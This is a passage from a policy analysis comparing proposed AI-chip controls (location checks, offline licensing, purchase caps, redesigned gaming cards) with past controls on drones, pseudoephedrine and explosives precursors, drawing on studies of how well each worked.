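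O'Gara and colleagues describe defenses against the obvious ways to cheat, all using ordinary cryptography. To prevent forgery, the regulator signs each license and the chip checks the signature. To stop an owner from loading the same license twice, licenses carry rising numbers and the chip rejects old ones. Each license also names the one chip it is for, to prevent its use on another chip. It is harder to stop an owner with good equipment from opening the chip and tampering with the meter or the circuit that slows the chip down.

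The engineer James Petrie has proposed spreading the control across the chip so that there is no single part to disable. As Ansari describes it, thousands of small security blocks would each check the license and shut off part of the chip's logic when the license expired. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

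Intel On Demand already did part of this commercially, by making customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of Intel's processors. But a government that cheated on an AI treaty might gain a military advantage rather than a few processor features, so it would be willing to spend far more than an Intel customer on bypassing the licensing.

### What exists in late 2026

| Feature | Stage | What is still missing |
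|---|---|---|
| Remote ID for drones | Required of US pilots since 2023 | Quick access to owners' names for all police forces; a reliable compliance rate |
| Signed proof of a chip's software and settings | Built into chips on sale, including the H100 | Protection against an owner with a well-equipped laboratory |
| Location checks by software | Prototypes on H100s | A worldwide network of trusted servers; trials on large numbers of chips |
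| Location checks or audits for exported chips, by law | In a pending bill, the Chip Security Act | Passage, then a rule from the Commerce Department |
| Offline licensing for AI chips | Designs on paper | Working prototypes, tamper-resistant meters and memory |
| Licenses that several governments must approve | An idea | A design, and an agreement on who would hold the keys |

Supporters of location checks say a software update could add them to existing chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that data-center customers could use to monitor their chips, including where they are. Customers who smuggle chips have no reason to install it, so it can't replace a legal requirement.

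Offline licensing is much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, manufacturers would keep selling many chips without the meters. O'Gara and colleagues therefore especially value methods that owners can add to the chips they already have.

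### Privacy, security and the off switch

Some opponents see location checks as surveillance. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that a check would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, and that the data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. It adds that data-center operators already monitor each chip's power use, which can reveal when a company is training a model. The comparison is fair, and such a rough location is far less intrusive than Remote ID, which lets strangers see where a drone's pilot is standing. But the data might not stay with companies, because the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce keep such records.

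Hackers could also misuse anything a government has built into a chip. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers chips that would inspect their own computations for signs of misuse. He calls this at best "a government-mandated security vulnerability" and at worst a way for the government to watch all AI computing on those chips. He also cites the Chinese hackers who broke into American phone networks, partly through wiretap systems that the law required phone companies to install.

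CAIS Action Fund replies that location software would not read a customer's data or models, and that it would use secure channels that Nvidia's chips already have. This is a good answer for location checks, though CSIS notes that any feature that "calls home" gives attackers a new target. The reply doesn't answer Ball's objection to chips that inspect computations. A licensing system would also make the regulator a target, since an attacker could steal its signing key and issue unlimited licenses, or stop it from issuing licenses and eventually halt data centers worldwide.

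Foreign governments worry most about the power to switch off their computers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip could track users or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had such a backdoor, but CSIS cites the episode as a sign that these features can easily damage trust. CSIS also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The chip set off a global backlash, and foreign companies advertised their own products as more private.

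CAIS Action Fund answers that the Chip Security Act expressly does not require a kill switch, and that the Clipper chip gave access to private messages while a location check would not. Supporters of offline licensing can't give the same answer, because offline licensing is meant to stop unlicensed chips from working. A government that issued the licenses could withhold them in a trade dispute as easily as in a safety emergency. One proposed safeguard would require approval from a majority of a group of governments, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked this out in detail.

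O'Gara and colleagues defend on-chip controls on different grounds, arguing that reliable controls could allow the United States to sell chips to countries it would otherwise refuse. A company in Malaysia might prefer a chip whose license Washington could let lapse to no chip, but it might also buy a Chinese chip instead.

### Where a chip is and what it is doing

A police officer can use Remote ID to learn that a drone is over a prison and that its pilot is in the parking lot, but not whether the drone is filming the roof or carrying drugs. The officer can go and look, though, and a drone over a prison is suspicious whatever it carries.

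It is much harder to infer a chip's use from its location. As CSIS points out, a chip in Singapore might be used by an American university or by a Chinese military contractor. The contractor could be renting the chip, so a location check would give the same result for both. The check is useful against smuggling, where the crime is that the chip is in the wrong country, but not against rental.

A missing signal is also hard to interpret. A drone that isn't broadcasting may belong to a smuggler, or it may be too light for the rule to apply. A chip that doesn't respond may be in Shanghai, in a warehouse as a spare, or in a data center kept offline for security. The Chip Security Act would let exporters use audits in such cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security would still have to follow up on missing chips, and Ball says it is short of money and uses outdated computer systems. Like the FAA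 in 2024, it could have plenty of signals and too few people to act on them.

Other tools could partly reveal what a chip is computing. The H100 already has counters that track its operations and its traffic with other chips. Ansari reports that software using similar measurements identified AI training correctly 95 percent of the time in data centers where nobody was trying to hide it. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against people who disguise their training, for example by adding pointless calculations or splitting a run among several providers. Even a perfect version could not show whether the model being trained was dangerous.

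Current proposals for location checks would not cover gaming cards in American homes. But O'Gara and colleagues mention that chip companies might want similar controls themselves, because some customers have broken Nvidia's terms by buying gaming cards in bulk for AI training. If the student's eight cards responded to location checks, Nvidia or a regulator would learn that they were still within about 50 miles of where she bought them, but not what she was using them for or whether she had given the password to a friend in Shanghai.

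## Purchase limits: cold medicine and methamphetamine

A purchase limit applies at the time of sale, unlike registers and location checks, which follow a product afterward. The best-studied example is the American limit on pseudoephedrine, the main ingredient in methamphetamine made in small domestic labs. After the states and Congress restricted its sale, police found far fewer such labs, but researchers could not detect any fall in methamphetamine use.

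### The rules at the counter

In 2004 Oklahoma became the first state to make pharmacies keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter, check photo identification and log every sale. More than 30 other states had passed laws on retail sales by November 2005, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013). In 2006 the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act set similar rules nationwide.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces the act. According to DEA's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006), the buyer must sign the logbook, and a false entry can bring five years in prison. The shop must keep each entry for at least two years and certify that it has trained its staff.

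The monthly limit of 9 grams equals 366 of the common 30-milligram tablets, or about 12 a day, which is well above what treating a cold requires. The daily limit of 3.6 grams applies to the shop, while the monthly limit applies to the buyer, who breaks the law by knowingly exceeding it. The DEA (2020) kept these retail requirements in a final rule, with one technical change.

### Moving to whatever stayed exempt

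The cap on cold medicine came after 15 years of narrower federal laws. Each law left some form of the ingredients unregulated, and methamphetamine producers switched to that form (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*). Ephedrine is a closely related medicine that producers can use instead of pseudoephedrine. The dates below come from Giommoni (2024), *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*.

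| In force from | What the law newly covered | What stayed exempt |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder | Tablets and other finished medicines |
| August 1995 | Medicines with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | Medicines that combined it with another active ingredient |
| October 1996 and October 1997 | Combination medicines, then pseudoephedrine medicines, in sales above 24 grams | Blister packs |
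| October 2001 | Sales above 9 grams | Blister packs |
| 2004 to 2006 | Retail sales of the remaining cold medicines, first by state law and then by federal law | From the logbook only, a single package with no more than 60 milligrams |

Each exemption spared ordinary customers some trouble but gave methamphetamine producers another product to switch to. The 2006 act finally covered every nonprescription medicine containing either ingredient. It also requires most tablets to come in blister packs, which earlier laws had exempted.

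### Fewer labs, about as much methamphetamine

Thirty-five states restricted retail sales between 2004 and 2006, but not all in the same month. Because the number of labs had begun to fall before most of the laws took effect, Dobkin and colleagues used the differences in timing to separate the laws' effect from national trends. For each month, they compared states that already had a law with states that didn't yet, allowing for each state's usual level and its own trend.

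The laws reduced police discoveries of labs by 36 percent, from 14 a month to about nine in an average state. Discoveries fell by 32 percent for labs that could make less than two ounces at a time and by 54 percent for those that could make two to eight ounces. The estimated drop for larger labs was 22 percent, which could have been due to chance. Dobkin and colleagues weighted the labs by capacity and estimated that domestic production fell by about 25 percent, with a range of 17 to 28 percent under other assumptions about capacity.

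Police never find every lab, so these figures are reliable only if the chance of discovery stayed about the same. Some officers used the new logbooks to visit people whose names kept appearing. If those visits made discovery more likely, the true decline was larger than 36 percent.

Methamphetamine averaged $49 a gram before the laws, and the estimated effects on its price ranged from a rise of $2.89 to a fall of $1.83, none distinguishable from zero. Purity, if anything, rose slightly. Drug tests of employees and hospital patients showed no change in use, and arrests for selling or possessing drugs in methamphetamine's legal category didn't change either.

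Dobkin and colleagues think supply from elsewhere made up the difference. Between 2004 and 2006, seizures of methamphetamine at the Mexican border rose by 19 percent, and seizures of labs in Mexico rose by 35 percent. But the laws could also affect only a limited share of the supply. The DEA estimated that domestic labs with a capacity below ten pounds supplied only 35 percent of American consumption in 2004. Losing a quarter of that would have cut the national supply by about 9 percent, so even if nothing had replaced it, the effect on use would have been small and hard to detect.

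A later study by Freylejer and Orr (2023) did find higher prices. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) lists the increases in a table as 30 to 35 percent near the Mexican border and 40 to 55 percent in the places farthest from it. Its text calls these increases minimal, but they were small only compared with what would have happened without imports. The laws more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, and imports removed 62 to 83 percent of the effect on prices. Freylejer and Orr therefore agree with the earlier study about the imports but not about whether users paid more.

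### Smurfing

The drop in labs did not last. GAO reports that police nationwide recorded more than 24,000 lab incidents in 2004, about 7,000 in 2007 and more than 15,000 in 2010. An incident can be a working lab, a dump site or a find of chemicals or equipment. Officials attributed the rebound to users learning a simpler way to make small batches, which took less medicine and equipment, and to producers organizing groups of people to buy the medicine.

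Smurfing means splitting a large purchase among many buyers so that each stays under the limit. An organizer might recruit relatives, students or homeless people, send each to buy the legal maximum, and collect the boxes. A box that cost $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100. The logbook entries can all be true, since no buyer needs to exceed the limit.

Electronic tracking fixes the simpler problem of one person buying the maximum at several shops that keep separate records. By December 2012, 19 states had systems in which shops enter each buyer's details into a shared database and the system blocks any sale that would put the buyer over the limit. Seventeen of these states used the National Precursor Log Exchange, which the medicine's manufacturers pay for. In 2011, when 11 states used it, the exchange recorded 15.5 million purchases and blocked about 435,000 others, or 2.7 percent of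 all attempts.

By contrast, *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* (Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham, 2015) cites a DEA estimate that 19.5 percent of retail pseudoephedrine went to illegal use. The two percentages come from different places and years, and one is a share of transactions while the other is a share of weight. Still, the gap suggests that most of the diverted medicine came from purchases that no cap would have blocked.

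False identification weakens the system further. In 2012, Tennessee police found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to buy 664 grams of pseudoephedrine over nine months. The tracking system had blocked one of their purchases. Eight people using their own names could have bought 648 grams in that time under the federal cap, so the false IDs gained them little beyond speed and anonymity.

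Between 2007 and 2011, lab incidents rose from 310 to 1,758 in Kentucky, from 114 to 1,006 in Oklahoma and from 603 to 2,326 in Tennessee, the three states that had tracked sales the longest. Tracking didn't stop the rise, but these are raw counts with no comparison group, so incidents might have risen even more without it. The Tennessee Comptroller's *Comptroller Releases Report on Methamphetamine Production in Tennessee* (2013) also found that small labs continued to operate despite the new laws.

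Blocking sales also removed a source of evidence for police. Indiana and Tennessee had earlier used systems that allowed excessive purchases but reported them. Such a purchase was itself an offense and could justify a search warrant. Officers in both states told GAO that once the system blocked these sales, they had fewer suspects to follow and investigations took longer.

### Tracking in Australia

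Australian pharmacies use a similar system called ProjectSTOP, which began in Queensland in 2005. Western Australia made it mandatory in November 2010. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* (Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 2.6 million requests for pseudoephedrine there between December 2007 and February 2014.

Requests per person fell by about 7 percent a year after tracking became mandatory. Refusals, which had been growing by 14 percent a year, then shrank by 20 percent a year. Pharmacists refused only 0.9 percent of requests over the whole period. The pattern is consistent with organized buyers giving up on pharmacies, but the study had no comparison state and measured sales, not drug supply.

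Research on Queensland's drug market was less encouraging. Treatment admissions and arrests for supplying methamphetamine rose after ProjectSTOP began. Reviewers disagree about whether one of the main studies, by Mazerolle and colleagues, found a decrease in production. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) reports that it did, while Giommoni and colleagues report that it found no significant change.

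### Requiring a prescription

Requiring a prescription makes smurfing harder, since each recruit has to persuade a doctor or nurse first. Oregon introduced this requirement for pseudoephedrine in July 2006, and Mississippi did so in July 2010.

Mississippi is the better test. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, used the synthetic control method, as the studies of Connecticut's gun permits did. Their synthetic Mississippi consisted almost entirely of Tennessee, the District of Columbia, Missouri and Kentucky. Over about two years, police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi, 77 percent fewer than the 3,403 estimated for the synthetic state. In a placebo test, none of the other states showed as large a drop.

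Methamphetamine prices in Mississippi didn't change measurably. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the drug was about as available as before, because small labs made so little of it. They had no usable data on drug use in the state, and they can't rule out that police looked for labs less often.

Oregon's prescription law is harder to judge because it took effect within four months of the federal limits, when few labs remained. A 2005 Oregon rule that confined sales to pharmacies and required a logbook had already cut lab seizures by 47 percent, according to a study that Giommoni and colleagues review. The same study found no further effect from the prescription law. GAO, however, credits prescription requirements with helping to reduce labs in both states.

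Closing small labs has benefits even if methamphetamine use doesn't fall, because labs burn people, poison homes and endanger children. Cunningham and colleagues cite national costs of $29 million for lab cleanup and $32 million for lab injuries and deaths in 2005, about a quarter of 1 percent of the $23 billion cost of all harm from methamphetamine. The lab figures leave out some large costs, though. Tennessee alone spent about $70 million on foster care for 1,625 children whom officials removed from homes with labs between 2007 and 2011.

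### The 2025 review

Giommoni and colleagues searched 13 databases for studies of whether controls on drug ingredients affect drug markets. They found 26 that met their standards, covering 37 interventions. They judged 14 of the interventions effective and 23 ineffective. Most of the studies concerned methamphetamine and the United States, and none covered a measure more recent than 2010.

| Target | Interventions | Effective |
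|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Companies that were diverting ingredients, which authorities shut down | 2 | 2 |

Measures against wholesalers and suppliers succeeded more often than measures at the shop counter. The comparison is rough, because "effective" covers very different results. A retail law could count as effective for reducing the number of labs, even if prices and drug use stayed the same. By contrast, after Mexico shut down a drug company in 2007, the share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by 35 percent. After a 2006 American rule on an industrial chemical, cocaine prices doubled and past-year cocaine use fell by 32 percent.

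The reviewers themselves ask for more evidence for these remarkable numbers. They say that if the American rule disrupted cocaine production in South America, other countries should have seen the same shortage, and that this should be checked. One team, led by James K. Cunningham (not the Cunningham of the Mississippi study), reported many of the successes. Giommoni reviewed 12 of the team's papers and found that the team sometimes overlooked other explanations for sudden changes and that similar rules had oddly different effects.

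The tally may also count one event twice. It counts as effective both a federal law that took effect in August 1995 and the closure of a diverting supplier in the same year. The underlying studies found that methamphetamine hospital admissions in California fell by 48 percent after the law and 50 percent after the closure, which could well be the same fall. Within 18 months of the closure, admissions had nearly returned to their old level.

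Giommoni and colleagues give three reasons why the other measures failed:

- Some covered chemicals that drug producers weren't using. A 2005 American rule on mixtures containing a heroin ingredient had no effect, probably because producers were buying the pure form.
- Others restricted small producers while large ones supplied most of the market. The retail limits on cold medicine belong here.
- In other cases producers found new sources or routes, as when production moved to Mexico.

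The Czech Republic shows how the last two can combine. Czech producers used to buy cold medicine in local pharmacies and make methamphetamine in kitchens. After the government restricted sales in 2009, the medicine came mainly from neighboring countries, and organized groups with much larger labs entered the market. Petruželka and Barták found no fall in methamphetamine arrests or poisonings. Both rose around 2013, when the police made drug markets a priority, so the limits may not have caused the increase.

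The American market had similarly come to depend on large foreign producers. By 2013 the DEA estimated that Mexican organizations made about 80 percent of the methamphetamine Americans used. According to Giommoni and colleagues, ingredient controls have since become harder to maintain because suppliers now offer unregulated chemicals, some designed for the purpose, that producers can turn into controlled ingredients. A purchase limit at an American pharmacy does not affect a foreign lab that gets its ingredients this way.

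### What the limits cost people with colds

In November 2014, Finlay and colleagues asked 2,000 people online to choose between hypothetical cold medicines with different prices and restrictions. They used the choices to calculate how much cheaper a box would have to be for people to accept each rule.

Respondents wanted $9.68 off a box to accept buying it from behind the counter and $14.17 off to accept needing a prescription. Having to show identification made no measurable difference. Purchase limits didn't lower what respondents would pay, and they even seemed willing to pay slightly more for a box with a limit, which the researchers call counterintuitive. Across about 57 million lawful boxes a year, the national cost would be roughly $550 million for counter sales and $810 million for prescriptions.

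Hypothetical choices may exaggerate these costs, since people can notice a restriction more in a survey than in a shop. Even at half the estimate, counter sales would cost lawful buyers about $275 million a year. That is several times the $61 million that Cunningham and colleagues cite for lab cleanup, injuries and deaths nationwide, though still small next to the total harm from methamphetamine.

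### A cap on chips per buyer

If Congress limited each retail buyer to two graphics cards or AI accelerators a month, the focus on small producers would matter most of the three reasons for failure. Companies that train frontier models order accelerators by the thousand from manufacturers and their distributors rather than from shops. Like the limit on cold medicine, a retail cap would mainly affect the people who contribute least to the problem.

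Applying the cap to large buyers would not work either. A person with a cold does not need 366 tablets a month, so quantity separates most lawful buyers of pseudoephedrine from drug producers. Lawful buyers of accelerators often need large quantities, so a limit low enough to prevent secret frontier training would also stop every cloud company from buying the chips it needs, unless the government granted exceptions. Officials would then be deciding how many chips each company could have, as they would under a licensing system.

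The risk that a purchase limit would cover the wrong products depends on how the law defines a chip. An exemption for gaming cards would resemble the exemption for tablets in blister packs. But those tablets contained the same ingredient as bottled ones, while gaming cards are a much poorer substitute for accelerators in large training runs, though they substitute well for small-scale misuse. Rented computing, which a purchase limit doesn't cover, would be a bigger gap.

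New suppliers would be less of a problem for chips than for methamphetamine, at least in manufacturing. Methamphetamine producers in Mexico could expand within a year or two, whereas very few companies can make an advanced accelerator. Buyers could still order chips from a country without a cap, as Czech methamphetamine producers did with cold medicine. A government could prevent much of this by working with chip manufacturers. Wholesale controls on drug ingredients have a better record than purchase limits, which gives some support to chip proposals that involve the manufacturers.

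If a country capped retail sales anyway, shops would have to share their records. Even then, the student could ask three friends to buy two cards each. The cap would also become less effective over time, because buyers could keep using old cards as they added new ones, whereas drug producers use up their tablets.

The inconvenience of buying from behind a counter would matter less for cards. If it bothered people as much as it did in the cold medicine experiment, it would be like raising the price of a $1,999 card by about half a percent. The limit itself would be a greater burden. Few people with a cold want several boxes at once, but the student needs eight cards for one project and would have to wait months for the last one.

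## Licenses for a stated need and altered products: fertilizer and explosives precursors

Several governments require private buyers of some chemicals to give a reason for wanting them. Shops don't need to ask for a reason when they apply a purchase limit. People can make homemade bombs from these chemicals, which are called explosives precursors, but most buyers want them for bleaching, metalwork or growing crops. Governments have also kept weaker versions on open sale so that most people never need a license.

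### Europe's rules for private buyers

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* bars members of the public from buying, holding or using certain chemicals above set concentrations. Member states may license exceptions. When deciding whether to grant a license, officials must consider whether the applicant has a legitimate need, whether a weaker or different product would do, how the applicant would store the chemical and whether the applicant has a criminal record.

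Professional users need no license, and farmers count as professionals even if they farm part-time. Sellers must still ask a business customer for identification and the intended use. They must also report suspicious purchases, large losses and thefts within 24 hours. The public can buy chemicals on a second list without a license, and sellers of these have only the duty to report.

By November 2025, at least 16 of the 27 EU member countries banned the chemicals for the public, and at least eight issued licenses for one or more of them, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025).

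The current regulation replaced one from 2013, under which countries could also let people buy some of the chemicals by signing a register. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) found that such registers were no obstacle to terrorists, especially those who planned to die in the attack. Investigators reportedly found many cases in which attackers had signed with their real names. Others got restricted chemicals by falsely claiming to be professionals, a term the 2013 rules didn't define.

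Reports from shops worked better, at least sometimes. In 2015 a German store reported a suspicious purchase, which helped police stop a planned attack on a bicycle race in Frankfurt.

Countries that issued licenses under the 2013 rules granted anywhere from 1 percent to 86 percent of applications. The European Commission suggests that this is because some countries granted licenses by default, while others refused them by default. Applicants with the same need therefore had very different chances depending on where they lived.

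It is hard to tell whether the rules prevented attacks. Twelve national authorities, 70 percent of those that submitted assessments, said the chemicals had become noticeably less available to the public. But deaths from terrorist bombs in the EU rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, soon after the rules began to apply, and the Commission had too little data to separate the rules' effect from other factors. The Commission is now preparing another revision, which may extend to other dangerous chemicals, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU law.

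### Twenty-one applications and 82 test purchases

The best evidence on a working license comes from the Netherlands. *Evaluatie van de Wet precursoren voor explosieven* (Kruize and Gruter, 2021), written for the government, evaluated the Dutch scheme under the older EU rules. From 2017 to 2020, officials received 21 applications, granting 11 and refusing 10. Another 54 people took the first step toward the required certificate of good conduct but never applied for a license.

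The police could object to an applicant, but in four years the scheme turned away nobody whom they considered dangerous. Every refusal came on the advice of the public health institute, which judged whether another product would do. Officials refused six of the seven applications for a strong bleaching agent, because the institute usually found that a weaker one was enough. They granted 10 of the 14 applications for an acid that hobbyists use on metals. The check may have deterred dangerous people from applying, but no one can tell from these figures whether it did.

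The application was free, but the certificate cost more than 30 euros and the applicant had to collect the license in person in Utrecht. Hobbyists and shopkeepers told Kruize and Gruter that some people avoided the process by getting the chemical through a friend with a business or a contact abroad. The evaluators couldn't count these people but suspected there were at least as many of them as applicants. Many shops stopped selling the restricted products because checking licenses wasn't worth the trouble for so few customers.

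Over the same four years, police registered 413 reports from sellers, six of them about thefts or losses. Online platforms made 42 percent of the reports and shops 39 percent. Only 19 concerned a product strong enough to require a license. About half of the buyers police identified were businesses, which the license didn't cover. The national explosives unit passed 90 reports to regional police for investigation and usually didn't learn the outcome. Shopkeepers weren't told the outcomes either, and several said this made them less willing to keep reporting.

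The unit also tested sellers. Between 2016 and 2018, officers posing as customers made 82 attempts to buy suspicious combinations of products, mostly in shops. Staff occasionally asked questions, and a few sales fell through, but nobody reported any of the 82 attempts. If those attempts were typical, the reporting rate for such purchases was probably below 4 percent. Real customers may sometimes behave more suspiciously than the officers did, which would explain why police received any reports. The unit made no test purchases in 2019 or 2020 because it was short of staff.

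### Britain, Australia and the United States

Great Britain also licenses private buyers. Applicants must show a need for the chemical and declare every past conviction, even one the law normally treats as spent, according to the Home Office's *Frequently asked questions*. Businesses don't need a license, but since 2023 sellers have had to ask them what they want the chemical for. A license lasts up to three years and isn't valid in Northern Ireland, which has its own scheme, according to the Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors*. The government keeps an applicant's details for 25 years and may share them with foreign governments, according to the Home Office's *Privacy notice*.

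In 2004 Australia's federal and state governments agreed to restrict ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that is also the main ingredient of mining explosives, to people with a license, with no exemption for farmers. Applicants must pass police and security checks, store the product securely, and show a legitimate need, such as farming or mining. Home gardening doesn't count. Each state runs its own scheme, and in 2008 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, criticized the differences between them.

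The United States passed a similar law in December 2007 but didn't put it into practice. Anyone buying or selling ammonium nitrate, farmers included, would have had to register with the Department of Homeland Security. Buyers would have had to state their intended use, and the department would have checked names against the terrorist watchlist. The department proposed a detailed rule in 2011. In December 2020, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program (ANSP)*, a web page from CISA, the agency in charge, still described how sellers "will be required" to turn away unregistered buyers and keep records for two years.

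Meanwhile the department required facilities with more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate to report it. A fertilizer depot in West, Texas, had not done so when it exploded in April 2013, killing 15 people. The department's list contained 1,345 facilities, but auditors who compared it with similar state records found it had missed as many as two-thirds of the sites, according to PBS's *Investigation reveals little oversight*. Some owners had broken the rule, while others were exempt. GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014) adds that the federal agencies for workplace safety and the environment didn't require facilities to report the chemical.

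In 2018 the National Academies compared four options for American retail sales: a ban on sales to the public, a license, a registry, and training and outreach with no new controls. A ban burdens hobbyists most. A license lets people with a good reason keep buying, but someone has to pay for the checks. A registry is the least trouble for buyers but, as the European attacks showed, doesn't stop anyone willing to sign. The committee didn't choose among the options and asked the government for a more rigorous analysis. Medical Xpress' *Greater oversight of precursor chemicals at retail level needed to reduce threat* (2017) reports that the committee did conclude that federal rules had neglected retail sales, especially online.

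### Asking why someone wants a chip

European precursor laws restrict sales to the public and mostly exempt businesses, whereas chip proposals mainly restrict businesses. Both approaches make sense because the dangers differ in scale. The National Academies note that a bomb small enough to carry requires many orders of magnitude less of a chemical than the commercial supply chain contains. A private buyer can therefore get a dangerous amount in a purchase too small for a wholesaler to notice. Almost everyone who buys enough accelerators for frontier training is a company, so a chip law that copied the exemption for professional users would exempt nearly everyone it was meant to cover.

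A need test for companies would also be hard to apply. An official can compare a farmer's fertilizer order with the size of his fields, but has no similar measure of how many chips a research project needs, and a cloud company needs as many as its customers want to rent. A company that bought chips for weather forecasting can also use them for something else the following week.

NCTV (2021), the Dutch counterterrorism office, tells sellers of explosives precursors to check a customer's details again if the contact person changes or the order grows sharply, and to confirm at delivery that whoever accepts the goods has the authority to do so. Chip distributors could usefully copy this routine without having to judge what anyone needs. The Dutch test purchases suggest that the government would have to keep checking whether distributors followed it, which should be easier with a few large distributors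 than with thousands of drugstores.

Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose factories and pharmacies must register and pass inspections. Xanax is still cheap, at about $14 for a month's supply, but the paperwork frustrates doctors and patients and sometimes leaves people without their prescriptions. The comparison works well for factories and large buyers. It works less well for individuals, because a patient needs a doctor to certify that she needs the drug, while someone buying a graphics card under Plan A would need no similar certification.

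Suppose a legislature did require the student who wants eight cards for her thesis to state a need for them. Under the Dutch standard, an official would ask whether another product would do, and could answer that she should rent. Renting equal capacity costs about $19 an hour, so five weeks of continuous use would cost roughly $16,000, as much as buying the cards. Whether renting is a reasonable alternative then depends on how long her project takes, which she may not know. Two officials could easily disagree, and the European refusal rates suggest that they would.

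### Weaker products on open sale

The European rules apply only above set concentrations, so a manufacturer can sell a sufficiently diluted product to anyone. Similarly, farmers and other professionals may buy concentrated ammonium nitrate fertilizer, while the public may buy only weaker kinds.

This seems to have affected far more people than the licenses did. The European Commission reported that alternatives existed for many, if not most, of the known legitimate uses, and that sellers had suffered no significant losses. In some countries that issued licenses, applications fell well below their first-year level, probably because people had found alternatives that worked. In the Netherlands, a country of 17 million people, an average of only five people a year applied for a license. Most of the others didn't need the strong products, and most of those who had a use for them could use weaker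 ones instead.

A weaker fertilizer is harder to misuse, but a determined group may still make bombs from it. In the 1970s the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted concentrated ammonium nitrate, and farmers used a diluted blend. The Irish Republican Army still made large bombs, using the blend. Insurgents in Afghanistan later did the same with a diluted fertilizer from Pakistan.

American officials asked whether an additive could permanently make ammonium nitrate useless for bombs. In 1998 a National Research Council committee found no practical additive that would do this reliably, and advised against requiring one. In 2013 the US government's Sandia National Laboratories announced a new fertilizer blend and gave up its patent rights so that any manufacturer could use it. To justify requiring such a blend, a government would need evidence that skilled bomb-makers couldn't undo the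 change and that crops would still grow.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia tried something similar with graphics cards in 2021, for commercial reasons. Cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid card owners for doing certain calculations. To get more cards to gamers, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 in February with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, while games ran normally. It also began selling separate processors for miners.

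The first version of the limiter held for less than a month, until Nvidia itself mistakenly released software that removed the limit. In May the company began shipping an improved limiter on several other cards. Independent programmers had recovered much of the lost speed by that summer, and all of it about a year after the improved limiter appeared.

The limiter's effect on sales is hard to isolate. Nvidia's gaming revenue reached record levels in 2021, and the company sold about half a billion dollars' worth of the mining processors in its 2022 fiscal year, which covered most of 2021. The limiter probably got some cards to gamers sooner, but gaming cards remained scarce and expensive until 2022, when cryptocurrency prices fell. That September, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining, which ended most of the demand from miners.

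A limiter on AI training would face the same difficulty. Cryptocurrency mining was profitable, so thousands of owners had a reason to want the limit removed, and once a few programmers had bypassed it, everyone else could download their workaround. Someone who diverts fertilizer has to repeat the work with every bag. A restriction in software, or in a chip's settings, may therefore fail everywhere within days of failing once. A download cannot restore circuits that the manufacturer left out of the chip.

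### Graphics cards that can't train AI

Plan A would consider redesigning consumer chips only if their production grew too much. Astral Codex Ten describes redesign as the more likely long-term answer and a tax on consumer hardware as a stopgap. The tax would hold demand at roughly its 2034 level until the new chips were ready.

The obvious objection to making graphics cards useless for AI is that graphics and AI use much the same mathematics. A graphics card turns an object on the screen by multiplying the coordinates of each point by a small grid of numbers, called a matrix, and adding up the results. It passes data through a layer of an AI model in the same way, but with a long list of numbers and a much larger matrix. The card couldn't draw anything without multiplication and addition. Many games now also have the card draw each picture at low resolution and run a small AI model to fill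 in the missing detail, so a card that was useless for AI would be worse for games.

Nvidia could recognize Ethereum mining because it was one particular calculation, but AI training takes many forms, and people constantly invent new ones. A chip designed to recognize all of them would have to inspect its owner's work, which raises the security and privacy objections to on-chip monitoring. It would also sometimes slow down a film studio's or a physicist's work by mistake.

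Supporters of redesign can answer that the card only has to be bad at training. If redesigned chips trained models at a tenth of today's efficiency and eventually replaced the old ones, training one frontier model would require 50 to 100 percent of the world's phones and computers, instead of Plan A's 5 to 10 percent. A government would then no longer need to worry about a secret network of gaming computers, even though each one could still do the calculations used in training.

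Designers have several ways to cause such a loss, because training makes demands that drawing doesn't:

- Training keeps many intermediate results, so it needs a lot of memory. Cutting memory would also hurt video editors and people who play detailed games.
- Training usually needs its running sums at higher precision. Chips could do that kind of arithmetic slowly.
- Fast connections between chips are the cheapest thing to take away from gamers, since a game usually runs on one card.

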